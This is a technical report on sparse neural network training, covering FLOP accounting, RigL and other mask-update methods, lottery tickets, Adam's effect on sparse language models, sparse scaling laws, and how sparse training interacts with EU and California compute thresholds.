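Even with frequent mask changes, the training run in the example needs far fewer operations than dense training. Its operation count rises from 0.10 to 0.13 of the dense count when the interval between mask changes is ΔT = 10, and to 0.25 when ΔT = 1. Evci and colleagues used an interval of 100 in most experiments, so the dense gradients add almost no operations on average.

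Liu, Mocanu and colleagues (2021), in *Selfish Sparse RNN Training*, classify RigL as lacking a fully sparse backward pass, whereas Evci and colleagues list its memory and FLOPs as proportional to those of a sparse network. The two descriptions are compatible because RigL's average operation count is close to that of a fully sparse method, but its occasional dense step requires hardware and software that can handle gradients for weights that aren't in the sparse network. Evci and colleagues suggest calculating these gradients piece by piece and storing only the largest.

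Gradual pruning needs a different calculation because the sparsity changes during training. The number of operations per step is the average of 3f_D(1 − s) over the training run, where s is the sparsity at each step. For a ResNet-50 that ends at 90 per cent sparsity, Evci and colleagues report 0.51 times the operations of dense training, assuming that the hardware can take advantage of every zero as soon as it appears.

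The value f_S = 0.1 is also an assumption. If attention and other parts that stay dense account for a tenth of a transformer's operations, 90 per cent sparsity in the rest gives f_S = 0.19, and the method with the fewest operations needs nearly twice as many as in the table.

### The same sparsity with different savings

In an image network, the number of FLOPs also depends on which layers the zeros are in. Image networks are built mainly from convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at many positions in the image. Layers that work at high resolution apply each weight at more positions, so a zero there saves more FLOPs.

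The number of multiplications in a sparse network depends on which layers lose weights as well as on the overall sparsity. For example, a network might have a first layer with 1,000 weights, each used at 900 positions, and a second with 9,000 weights, each used at 100 positions. Each layer needs 900,000 multiplications. At 80 per cent sparsity, 2,000 of the 10,000 weights remain. If both layers lose 80 per cent of their weights, 20 per cent of the multiplications remain, but 56 per cent remain if the first layer keeps all its weights and the second keeps 1,000.

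Evci and colleagues found a difference of this kind in ResNet-50. With 80 per cent sparsity in every layer except the first, which they kept dense, training with a fixed mask took 0.23 of the dense FLOPs. With a rule called Erdős–Rényi–Kernel (ERK), it took 0.42. ERK gives each layer a density proportional to

(inputs + outputs + kernel width + kernel height) / (inputs × outputs × kernel width × kernel height)

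where inputs and outputs are numbers of channels and the kernel is the grid of weights. Small layers therefore keep more of their weights. For example, a layer with 256 inputs, 64 outputs and a 1 × 1 kernel gets 5.4 times the density of a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a 3 × 3 kernel. In ResNet-50, the layers that ERK favours also account for much of the computation. Researchers use it anyway because it tends to give better accuracy at the same sparsity.

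The number of operations saved depends on both the spread of zeros and the treatment of gradients. With f_S = 0.42, a method that needs all weight gradients at every step uses (2 × 0.42 + 1)/3 = 0.61 times the operations of dense training. Evci and colleagues list this figure for Sparse Networks from Scratch with ERK. Training an "80 per cent sparse" ResNet-50 can therefore save 77 per cent of the operations or only 39 per cent.

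This problem is smaller in language models. Every linear layer in a transformer uses each of its weights once per token, so moving zeros from one linear layer to another doesn't change the count. The share of the computation that lies outside the sparse layers matters more.

### FLOPs on paper and FLOPs on the chip

All the ratios above are theoretical, based on the operations a machine would perform if it could skip every zero without overhead. In most experiments, the machine skips none of them. The software stores a full matrix, multiplies it by a mask of ones and zeros, and then runs a dense matrix multiplication. The network learns exactly as a sparse network would, so the accuracy results are valid, but the machine executes as many FLOPs as in dense training, plus a small number for the mask.

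Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the main dynamic sparse training methods up to then, including RigL, all simulated sparsity in this way because software libraries and hardware offered little support for truly sparse networks. They mentioned one exception, a program that trained such networks with over a million neurons on a laptop.

The convention is still in use. Lunk, Scott and Bungert (2026), in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent*, present a method that starts with 99 per cent of the weights at zero. For 99 steps it updates only the non-zero weights, and at the next step it computes the full gradient and can activate others. The method builds on an earlier one, LinBreg, which computes the full gradient every time. With the formulas of Evci and colleagues, Lunk and colleagues arrive at these theoretical costs for three image networks trained on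 CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures:

| Network | LinBreg | Multilevel method |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet28-10 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| VGG16 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

LinBreg's operation count cannot fall below a third of that of dense training, because it computes dense weight gradients at every step. The new method avoids most of that computation, at least in theory.

Lunk and colleagues acknowledge that calculated savings differ from actual ones, and they measured the difference by training ResNet18 for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a laptop processor. With the standard PyTorch software, their method took slightly longer than dense training, because the program still calculated full gradients and the update rule was more complicated. They then replaced layers with versions from SparseProp, a library that skips zeros but runs only on ordinary processors, wherever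 this made the layer faster. This cut training time by 49 per cent compared with the PyTorch version of their method.

The theoretical saving for the same network was 88 per cent. The operations were counted over 200 epochs and the time was measured over ten, so the two figures don't cover the same run. They still show how much of a theoretical saving can be lost even with software written for the purpose, and without such software all of it was lost.

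A theoretical count is still useful for showing what a method could save on suitable hardware and for comparing methods that nobody has yet implemented efficiently. It does not measure the resources a particular run used.

### What a reported saving should include

A reader can interpret a ratio such as 0.06 only with some further information, and the papers discussed here show why each item matters.

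- *The baseline.* Lunk and colleagues write that their method reduces FLOPs to 6 per cent of ordinary dense training while maintaining accuracy. The accuracy it maintains is LinBreg's. On WideResNet28-10 both reached 91.7 per cent, and the dense network reached 93.8. Cost and accuracy should refer to the same baseline.
- *The layers in the count.* Both teams include convolutional and linear layers and leave out normalisation. Sparsity needs the same care. For MobileNet, a compact image network, Evci and colleagues keep some layers dense and quote the sparsity of the others, so that their "90 per cent" is 89 per cent of the whole network.
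- *Mask updates.* The paper should state which gradients the method needs and how often it needs them, since the answer can change the cost from 0.10 to 0.70.
- *The length of training.* RigL comes close to dense accuracy on ResNet-50 at 80 per cent sparsity only after five times the usual number of steps. That run takes 1.14 times the FLOPs of normal dense training, or 2.09 times with ERK.
- *Tuning runs.* Evci and colleagues tried four update intervals and three values for the share of weights to replace. Twelve full runs at 0.23 each would cost as much as 2.8 dense runs. A developer who can reuse the settings avoids this expense, but one who has to find new settings for a new model does not.

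Enough detail also lets readers catch mistakes. An appendix table by Evci and colleagues lists the operations of a 95 per cent sparse network with a fixed mask, as a fraction of the dense network's, as 0.08 for a forward pass and 0.23 for training. By their own formula the two fractions must be equal, because training takes three times as many operations as a forward pass for both networks. The 0.23 matches the figure for 80 per cent sparsity, so someone probably copied it from the earlier table.

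### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOPs to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

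California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

The largest runs are well above both limits. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs if the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples.

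Lawmakers use compute because developers can estimate it before they train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders can check it and that it rises with cost, so the rules target developers with the most resources. They acknowledge that compute is imperfectly linked to a model's abilities, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

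The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate training data that isn't public, even samples they later discard. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and recomputation. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent.

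Developers may choose how to arrive at the number. One way is to calculate it from the design of the model, for example with 6ND. The other starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × average utilisation

For a dense model, the two approaches should roughly agree once the developer subtracts recomputation from the hardware figure. For a sparse model, they can differ by a factor of ten. If a dense run would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, training the same network at 90 per cent sparsity with rare mask updates has a theoretical count of about 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. But if the software only simulates the sparsity with a mask, the chips still perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold, and a margin of 30 per cent is far too small to cover the difference.

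The guidelines contain no rule for this case. They limit 6ND to "some dense large language models" and otherwise refer to the number of operations performed, which, read literally, includes multiplications by zero. A developer could argue that these multiplications contribute nothing to the model's abilities and so fall outside the general rule. The literal reading is safer for developers. It is also easier to verify, because the Commission can't tell from records of chip use which numbers were zero.

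Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar question, but the answer is clearer. Suppose a model has 600 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the weights in 6ND gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is above the threshold. Counting only the active weights gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is well below it. The second figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips perform, because they don't run the idle experts.

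If hardware could skip individual zeros as well, sparse training would lower a model's legal operation count without necessarily making it less capable. The EU AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect technical developments, such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" (Article 51, ai-act-law.eu).

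So far the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using such limits to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing press reports of an internal note, lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

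## Training with most weights held at zero

Holding 90 per cent of a network's weights at zero can cut the operations of a training run to about a tenth. This saving is useful only if the sparse network learns as well as a dense one, which it usually doesn't. Engineers can train a dense network, prune 90 per cent of its weights and lose almost no accuracy. But if they reset the remaining weights to new random values and retrain the same sparse network from scratch, it generally ends up less accurate.

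Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, demonstrated the problem by training randomly chosen subnetworks of small image networks. The sparser the subnetwork, the more slowly it learned and the lower its final accuracy. A pruned network has enough weights to hold a good solution, since pruning produced one, but such a solution is hard to reach by training with most weights held at zero.

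### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin's explanation concerns the random values that weights have before training. They propose that a dense network contains a subnetwork that matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps when trained alone from its original values. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket. According to MIT News, the team compared training a large network to buying every possible lottery ticket to be sure of holding the winner.

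Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask of ones and zeros. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Suppose the dense network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask with far fewer ones than zeros gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a.

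The procedure for finding a ticket has four steps:

1. Give a dense network random starting values θ₀.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, which gives the mask m.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀.

Frankle and Carbin got the smallest tickets by repeating steps 2 to 4, typically removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time. For LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6 per cent of the weights did about as well as the full network. The mask alone can't explain the 21 per cent ticket's success, because a network with the same mask but new starting values took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest held-out loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

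Finding a ticket takes more computation than it saves in a single training run. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights per round leaves 10.7 per cent after ten rounds. If operations fall in proportion to the weights and the hardware skips every zero, those ten rounds take as much computation as 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 dense runs. Training the ticket then saves about 0.9 of a dense run, so a developer would have to train it five times to recover the computation spent on the search. The search also produces a trained sparse network, so there is little reason to train the ticket. Liu and Wang call the hypothesis an "existence proof" and class the search as a method that starts from a dense network.

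The original form of the hypothesis also fails on larger problems. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested it on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network with the ticket's mask and starting values reached 73.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.1 for a random mask, and fell 2.4 points short of the full network. The sparse network could match the full one when they instead reset its weights to their values from about 5.5 per cent of the way through training or later. A large network thus seems to need a short period of dense training before this procedure can find a usable ticket.

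The same study shows that a small benchmark can easily make a sparse method look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with random masks matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 16.8 per cent of its weights remaining. ResNet-20, a much smaller network, lost accuracy once random masks left fewer than 80 per cent. A good result for VGG-16 with 20 per cent of its weights is therefore weak evidence for any method, because choosing the weights at random works too. Liu and Wang advise against drawing final conclusions from CIFAR or handwritten digits for a similar reason.

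More recent work explains why a ticket's mask doesn't suit other starting values. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two training runs can therefore learn similar features in different positions, so a mask from one run removes the wrong weights in the other. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained two dense networks, matched their neurons by comparing activations, and rearranged the mask from one to fit the other. With a 90 per cent sparse ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rearranging the mask raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.4 per cent. The ticket with its own starting values reached 91.2 per cent, and the dense network 92.8. On ImageNet the gain was nearly two points at high sparsity, but accuracy remained well below the ticket's. The technique needs two dense training runs, and Adnan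 and colleagues present it as a way of understanding tickets and do not claim that it saves computation.

### Methods that start sparse

To save operations, a method has to choose its weights without training the dense network first. The main methods differ in which weights they remove, which they add and when:

| Method | Removes | Adds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | Random weights | None | Once, before training |
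| SNIP | Weights with the smallest product of value and gradient | None | Once, before training |
| SET | Weights closest to zero | Random absent weights | At intervals |
| SNFS | Weights closest to zero | Absent weights with the largest averaged gradients | At intervals |
| RigL | Weights closest to zero | Absent weights with the largest current gradients | At intervals |

SNIP, or Single-Shot Network Pruning, estimates how much each weight matters before training begins. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly w times its gradient, so weights with a small product look safe to remove. The estimate needs very little computation. However, it is based on an untrained network, and SNIP never revises its choice of which weights to remove.

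Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) dates from 2018. Evci and colleagues believe it was the first method to keep a network sparse throughout training while changing the mask. It drops the weights closest to zero, whose removal should affect the output least, and picks replacements at random. This requires no information about absent weights, but a useful one may stay absent for a long time. If a layer has 900,000 absent weights and SET activates 30,000 at a time, each has a one in thirty chance of being picked.

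Sparse Networks from Scratch (SNFS) guides this search with a running average of every weight's gradient. The average smooths out differences between batches but requires dense gradients at every step. SNFS also moves weights between layers during training.

### RigL step by step

Evci and colleagues designed RigL, short for "The Rigged Lottery" and pronounced "wriggle", to train a sparse network without needing a lucky start. Their procedure is:

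1. Choose a sparsity for each layer and a random mask to match.
2. Train the active weights for a fixed interval, usually 100 steps.
3. In each layer, drop a fraction of the active weights, starting with those closest to zero.
4. Compute the gradient of every weight in the layer, including the absent ones, on a single batch.
5. Activate as many absent weights as were dropped, choosing those with the largest gradients regardless of sign, and start them at zero.
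6. Return to step 2, replacing a smaller fraction at each change.

The fraction replaced at step t is

f(t) = (α/2) · (1 + cos(πt / T_end))

where α is the initial fraction, usually 0.3, and T_end is the step at which the mask stops changing. In the ImageNet experiments T_end was 25,000 out of 32,000 steps. For a layer with a million weights at 90 per cent sparsity, 100,000 are active. RigL replaces about 30,000 of them at the first change, 15,000 at step 12,500 and 4,400 at step 18,750. The early changes search widely, and the final 7,000 steps train a fixed network. Evci and colleagues found that stopping the changes before the end gave slightly better results.

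If new weights start at zero, adding them doesn't change the network's output. These weights can still learn, and Liu and Wang list the belief that they can't among the common misconceptions in the field. A weight's gradient is the input it multiplies times the rate at which the loss changes with the output it feeds, and that product doesn't include the weight's own value.

In the small-matrix example from the start of this report, the inputs are 5, 1, 2 and 3, and the first output uses only the second input. If the loss rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in that output, the absent weights for the other three inputs have gradients of 2.0, 0.8 and 1.2. With room for one new weight in this row, RigL would activate the one for the input of 5. The learning rate sets the size of each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, a simple update would then change the new weight from 0 to −0.2.

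Gradients show only which weights would reduce the loss fastest at that moment and on that batch. A weight that becomes useful only in combination with others may have a small gradient. RigL can later correct a poor choice by dropping the weight if it stays close to zero.

### Why changing the mask helps

With a fixed mask, training can adjust only the weights it started with. If every small adjustment to them raises the loss, training is stuck, even if changing a weight held at zero would lower it.

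Evci and colleagues looked for evidence of this in sparse ResNet-50 networks. They took one solution from training with a fixed mask and a better one from pruning, and measured the loss along paths between them. The loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line. They then searched for curved paths that used only the weights in the two sparse networks, and again found a barrier. When they allowed the path to use all the weights of the dense network, they found one along which the loss fell almost steadily.

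They also restarted training from the poor solution. With the mask still fixed, the network stayed there, whereas RigL escaped and reached a lower loss. The restart is stronger evidence than the search for a path, because it shows directly that changing the mask let training continue from where it had stopped. They tried only some curves in the search, so a path could still exist.

### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

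The main test of RigL compares sparse versions of ResNet-50 with the dense network, which reached 76.8 per cent accuracy after 32,000 steps. The table below gives theoretical training FLOPs as a fraction of those for that dense run. All the sparse networks in the table have the same sparsity in nearly every layer. Evci and colleagues narrowed the layers of the small dense network to give it about as many weights as the sparse ones.

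| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Cost | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6 | 0.23 | 65.8 | 0.10 |
| SNIP | 72.0 | 0.23 | 67.2 | 0.10 |
| Small dense network | 72.1 | 0.20 | 68.9 | 0.12 |
| SET | 72.9 | 0.23 | 69.6 | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 0.23 | 72.0 | 0.10 |
| Small dense network, 5× steps | 73.9 | 1.01 | 71.3 | 0.60 |
| RigL, 5× steps | 76.6 | 1.14 | 75.7 | 0.52 |
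| Gradual pruning | 75.6 | 0.56 | 73.9 | 0.51 |
| Gradual pruning, 1.5× steps | 76.5 | 0.84 | 75.2 | 0.76 |

Sparse training with a fixed mask did worse than training a narrower dense network, but changing the mask during training reversed that result. At 90 per cent sparsity, RigL beat the small dense network by 3.1 points using slightly less compute, and by 4.4 points when both trained five times longer. Choosing new weights by gradient put RigL 2.4 points ahead of SET, which chooses them at random. These gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was mostly about 0.1 points.

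No sparse network in the comparison matched the dense network's 76.8 per cent accuracy with fewer training FLOPs. RigL came within 1.1 points using about half the dense run's FLOPs, and within 0.2 points using 14 per cent more FLOPs than the dense run. Only the longer RigL run at 80 per cent sparsity with the ERK rule exceeded the dense network's accuracy, reaching 77.1 per cent with 2.09 times as many FLOPs.

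Gradual magnitude pruning, a strong competitor to RigL, starts with the dense network and gradually removes the smallest weights during a single training run. Researchers introduced it in 2017 to avoid the repeated retraining of earlier methods, which removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights per round and took ten rounds to reach 90 per cent sparsity. At 80 per cent sparsity, gradual pruning reached 76.5 per cent accuracy with 0.84 times the FLOPs of dense training, while RigL needed 1.14 times for 76.6 per cent. Evci and colleagues write that RigL with uniform sparsity beats pruning at every sparsity level with fewer FLOPs, but these figures contradict that at 80 per cent. At 90 per cent sparsity RigL does do better, reaching 75.7 per cent accuracy with 0.52 times the dense FLOPs, compared with 75.2 per cent at 0.76 times for pruning.

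Gradual pruning starts with a dense network, so it can't produce a sparse network larger than the largest dense one a developer can train. RigL has no such limit in principle. Its advantage over pruning may therefore matter most for networks too large to train densely, which these experiments did not include.

The comparison also lacks a full dense ResNet-50 trained for about 16,600 steps, with the learning rate schedule shortened to fit. That run would take as much computation as training at 90 per cent sparsity for five times the usual number of steps. The table therefore shows that RigL is better than a narrow dense network, but not whether it is better than a short dense run. The dense network might also have improved with more than 32,000 steps, as the sparse ones did.

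Evci and colleagues nearly doubled the width of MobileNet and made it 75 per cent sparse, so that it had as many weights as the ordinary dense version and used about as many FLOPs per image. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 76.4 per cent. But they list the sparse network as trained for five times the normal number of steps and give no such multiple for the dense one, so the sparse network probably took more computation to train.

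Their one language experiment was less favourable to RigL. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time, on Wikipedia articles. RigL did better than the other sparse training methods but did not match gradual pruning.

### An independent check

Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *Reproducibility Report Rigging the Lottery*, wrote their own version of RigL, mainly from the description in the original paper. Their CIFAR-10 results were within 0.1 points of the published ones. They also trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures with 100 classes, and concluded that RigL does better than earlier dynamic methods for a given training budget. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet experiments, so their study did not check the most important results.

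The benefit from gradients appears smaller in their figures than in the ImageNet table. At 80 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-100, RigL reached 73.5 per cent accuracy and SET, which uses random growth, reached 73.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, SET was ahead by 0.1 points. But when the researchers doubled the training time at 90 per cent sparsity, SET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by 15 points between runs, which suggests that at least one run failed.

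The CIFAR results come closer to showing that sparse training can save compute while matching dense accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RigL at 80 per cent sparsity, with more weights in the small layers and twice the usual number of steps, reached 74.4 per cent accuracy using 0.76 times the compute of dense training. The dense network reached 74.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.38. On CIFAR-10, RigL reached 93.3 per cent with 0.70 times the compute, and the dense network reached 93.4 per cent. These differences are too small to count as a loss of accuracy, but both datasets are much easier than ImageNet, and again no dense network was trained for fewer steps as a comparison.

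Sundar and Dwaraknath also trained a lottery ticket on CIFAR-10. Its cost of 0.45 equals the cost of gradual pruning (0.32) plus that of one further sparse run (0.13), so they apparently took the mask from a single pruning run. At 90 per cent sparsity, the ticket reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for gradual pruning alone.

In the report, an automated search over the update interval and the fraction replaced, with 15 trials for each setting, improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points and usually by 0.2 or less. A developer could probably reuse the published settings for similar image networks without tuning them again.

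### Language models and the problem with Adam

These settings do not carry over well to language models. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* compares the methods on a LLaMA model with 350 million weights, trained on 2.6 billion tokens of web text. The paper measures quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

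| Method | 50% sparsity | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |

Of the first three methods, a fixed mask does best, followed by choosing weights at random and then choosing them by gradient, which is the reverse of the order on ImageNet. The order was also reversed for Qwen, another language model, at 600 million weights.

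The researchers trace the problem to Adam, the update rule that most language model developers use. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by α · m/√v, where α is the learning rate. At each step, m keeps 90 per cent of its old value and takes 10 per cent from the new gradient g, while v keeps 99.9 per cent and takes 0.1 per cent from g². A newly activated weight has no history, so after its first gradient m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². The size of its first change is

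α · 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.16α

whatever the size of the gradient. Established weights usually change by less than α, because positive and negative gradients partly cancel in m. Adam has a correction for missing history, but it depends on the number of steps since training began and has worn off by the time most new weights arrive. Thousands of them therefore make oversized jumps at once, and the loss spikes after every change of mask.

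Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers dropped weights without adding new ones, the spikes disappeared. When they preserved Adam's averages for the weights they added, the spikes shrank or vanished. The explanation also fits the earlier results on ImageNet, where Evci and colleagues used an update rule that, unlike Adam's, does not divide by √v. They did use Adam for their language experiment, where RigL fell short of pruning, but nobody has shown that Adam was the reason.

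Sparse Memory-Efficient Training (SMET) is the proposed remedy. It chooses new weights at random, as SET does, but counts Adam's steps separately for each new weight, which limits the weight's first change to about α. It also raises the learning rate of new weights from zero over ten steps, and multiplies the overall learning rate by 1/√d, where d is the density, which doubles the rate at 25 per cent density.

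Much of the improvement comes from combining the higher learning rate with the gentler start. At 90 per cent sparsity, the gentler start alone lowered perplexity from 28.98 to 27.67, still slightly worse than the 27.44 of a fixed mask. The higher learning rate alone gave 28.20, and the two together gave 25.85. The paper doesn't make clear whether the networks with fixed masks also had the higher rate. If they did not, part of SMET's lead over them may come from the learning rate rather than from changing the mask.

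In a separate comparison with dense training, SMET comes very close:

| Model size | Dense perplexity | SMET perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.06 | 33.38 |
| 130 million | 25.08 | 25.21 |
| 350 million | 18.80 | 18.90 |
| 1 billion | 15.56 | 15.61 |

For the largest model, the difference corresponds to losses of 2.745 and 2.748. The paper does not give the sparsity next to these results, so they can't be converted into a saving in FLOPs. The dense figures come from an earlier study, which may have used different amounts of text. For the smallest model, the comparison lists 1.1 billion tokens and the settings for SMET list 1.3 billion, so extra text could explain why the sparse model did better at that size. Both list 13.1 billion for the largest model.

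*Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) describes DynaDiag, a method that keeps the remaining weights on diagonals of each matrix. In tests on two sizes of GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia text at 40 to 90 per cent sparsity, DynaDiag achieved lower perplexity than other dynamic sparse methods, and its lead grew at higher sparsity. Wu and colleagues carried out 500 training runs with SET's rule, on networks with 15 million to 960 million non-zero weights and sparsity of up to 93.75 per cent. They tested their predictions on networks that would have up to 7.68 billion weights if dense.

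All of these models are small by current standards. Densely training a model with a billion weights on 13.1 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and training Grok 4 took roughly five million times as many. The SMET experiments are mixed evidence of what would happen at that scale. As the models grew, the gap in perplexity between sparse and dense networks narrowed, which favours sparse training, but the loss spikes became larger without the remedy for Adam.

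## Whether sparse models win at equal training cost

In the SMET experiments, a sparse language model with a billion weights nearly matched its dense counterpart. This does not show a saving, because a smaller dense network, or the full one trained for a shorter time, might have done equally well on the same budget. Since 2023, several research groups have tested this on language models and found savings ranging from none to tenfold. Much of the spread comes from which dense network each group chose for comparison.

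### Three dense networks to compare with

Suppose a sparse network has 100 million non-zero weights at 75 per cent sparsity, so that its dense-equivalent size is 400 million. Researchers can compare it with three different dense networks:

- *The full-size network* has 400 million weights and trains on the same data. If the sparse network matches it, the missing weights were dispensable. But 400 million may have been more than the data could make use of, and then a smaller dense network would have come close too.
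- *The small network* has 100 million weights, as many as the sparse one keeps, and also trains on the same data. If the sparse network beats it, the freedom to place 100 million weights in 400 million positions has improved the model. The sparse run may still have cost more, especially if it began with the full network.
- *The equal-cost network* can have any size and any length of training, provided that its run takes as many FLOPs as the sparse one. Only this comparison tests whether sparsity makes training cheaper.

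On a small data set, a sparse model can easily beat a dense model trained for longer or a smaller dense model, as Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. A dense ResNet-50 soon overfits if it trains on ImageNet for much longer than usual, so extra computation helps it little. Shrinking it to a tenth of its size doesn't give a competitive small network either, because good small image networks used to need careful design by hand.

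Transformers trained on very large data sets keep improving for a long time as training continues, and making one narrower or shallower gives a strong smaller model. Suppose an engineer trains a transformer for 100,000 steps and then prunes half its weights. By Frantar and colleagues' standard, the fair comparison is with a dense network half the size, trained for 200,000 steps plus as many more as the compute used for pruning would allow. In 2023, they considered it unclear whether sparse networks could outperform such dense networks at all.

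### The Chinchilla law

No one can train every possible equal-cost network, so researchers estimate their losses with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller runs. The usual one takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their measurements.

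A dense run takes about 6ND FLOPs, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which in practice means roughly 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models for much longer than this, because a small model is cheaper to use afterwards. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, for example, saw about 14 times the Chinchilla amount of text, according to Frantar and colleagues.

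### Pruning during training roughly breaks even

Frantar and colleagues added sparsity to this law. They trained 48 versions of T5, a Google language model, and 112 image transformers, with up to 85 million non-zero weights and at 0, 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent sparsity. All the sparse networks began dense and lost their smallest weights gradually. The researchers also tried RigL, which did no better and was more sensitive to its settings as the models grew. Their formula is

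L(S, N, D) = (a_S · (1 − S)^b_S + c_S) / N^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

where S is the sparsity and N counts only the non-zero weights. Sparsity appears in the size term alone, so in this law it helps equally at any amount of data.

For T5, the expression in brackets falls from 61.8 for a dense network to 51.2 at 75 per cent sparsity. A dense network would need 2.16 times as many weights for the same improvement. The gains diminish quickly as sparsity rises. The expression can never fall below the constant c_S, which is 45.0, so no level of sparsity could improve the network more than multiplying its weights by about 3.7 would.

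The cost has no such ceiling. For the first quarter of the run the network is dense and 1/(1 − S) times as large as the final one. Pruning takes up the next half, with an average density of 1 − 0.75S, and the last quarter trains the final sparse network. Relative to the small dense network on the same data, the theoretical cost is therefore

(0.25 + 0.5 · (1 − 0.75S)) / (1 − S) + 0.25

At S = 0.75 the numerator is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4375 ≈ 0.47. Dividing by 0.25 gives 1.875, and the final quarter of the run brings the total to about 2.1. The full-size dense network takes 4 units on this scale, so the sparse run uses 0.53 of its FLOPs. A paper could accurately report this as a 47 per cent saving over the full-size network or as more than double the FLOPs of a dense network that takes 1 unit.

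The table combines the gain and the cost from the T5 figures to compare sparse training with training a dense network of equal quality. The last column assumes software that multiplies by every zero, so each run executes as many FLOPs as training the full-size network.

| Sparsity | Cost, relative to the small dense network | Size of the dense network it matches | Theoretical FLOPs, relative to that network | Executed FLOPs, relative to that network |
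|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 2.1 | 2.16 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| 87.5% | 3.6 | 2.63 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Pruning during training saves at best about 14 per cent of the theoretical FLOPs. At 75 per cent sparsity it saves nothing, and at higher sparsity it takes more compute. If the hardware cannot skip the pruned weights, pruning takes more compute at every sparsity level.

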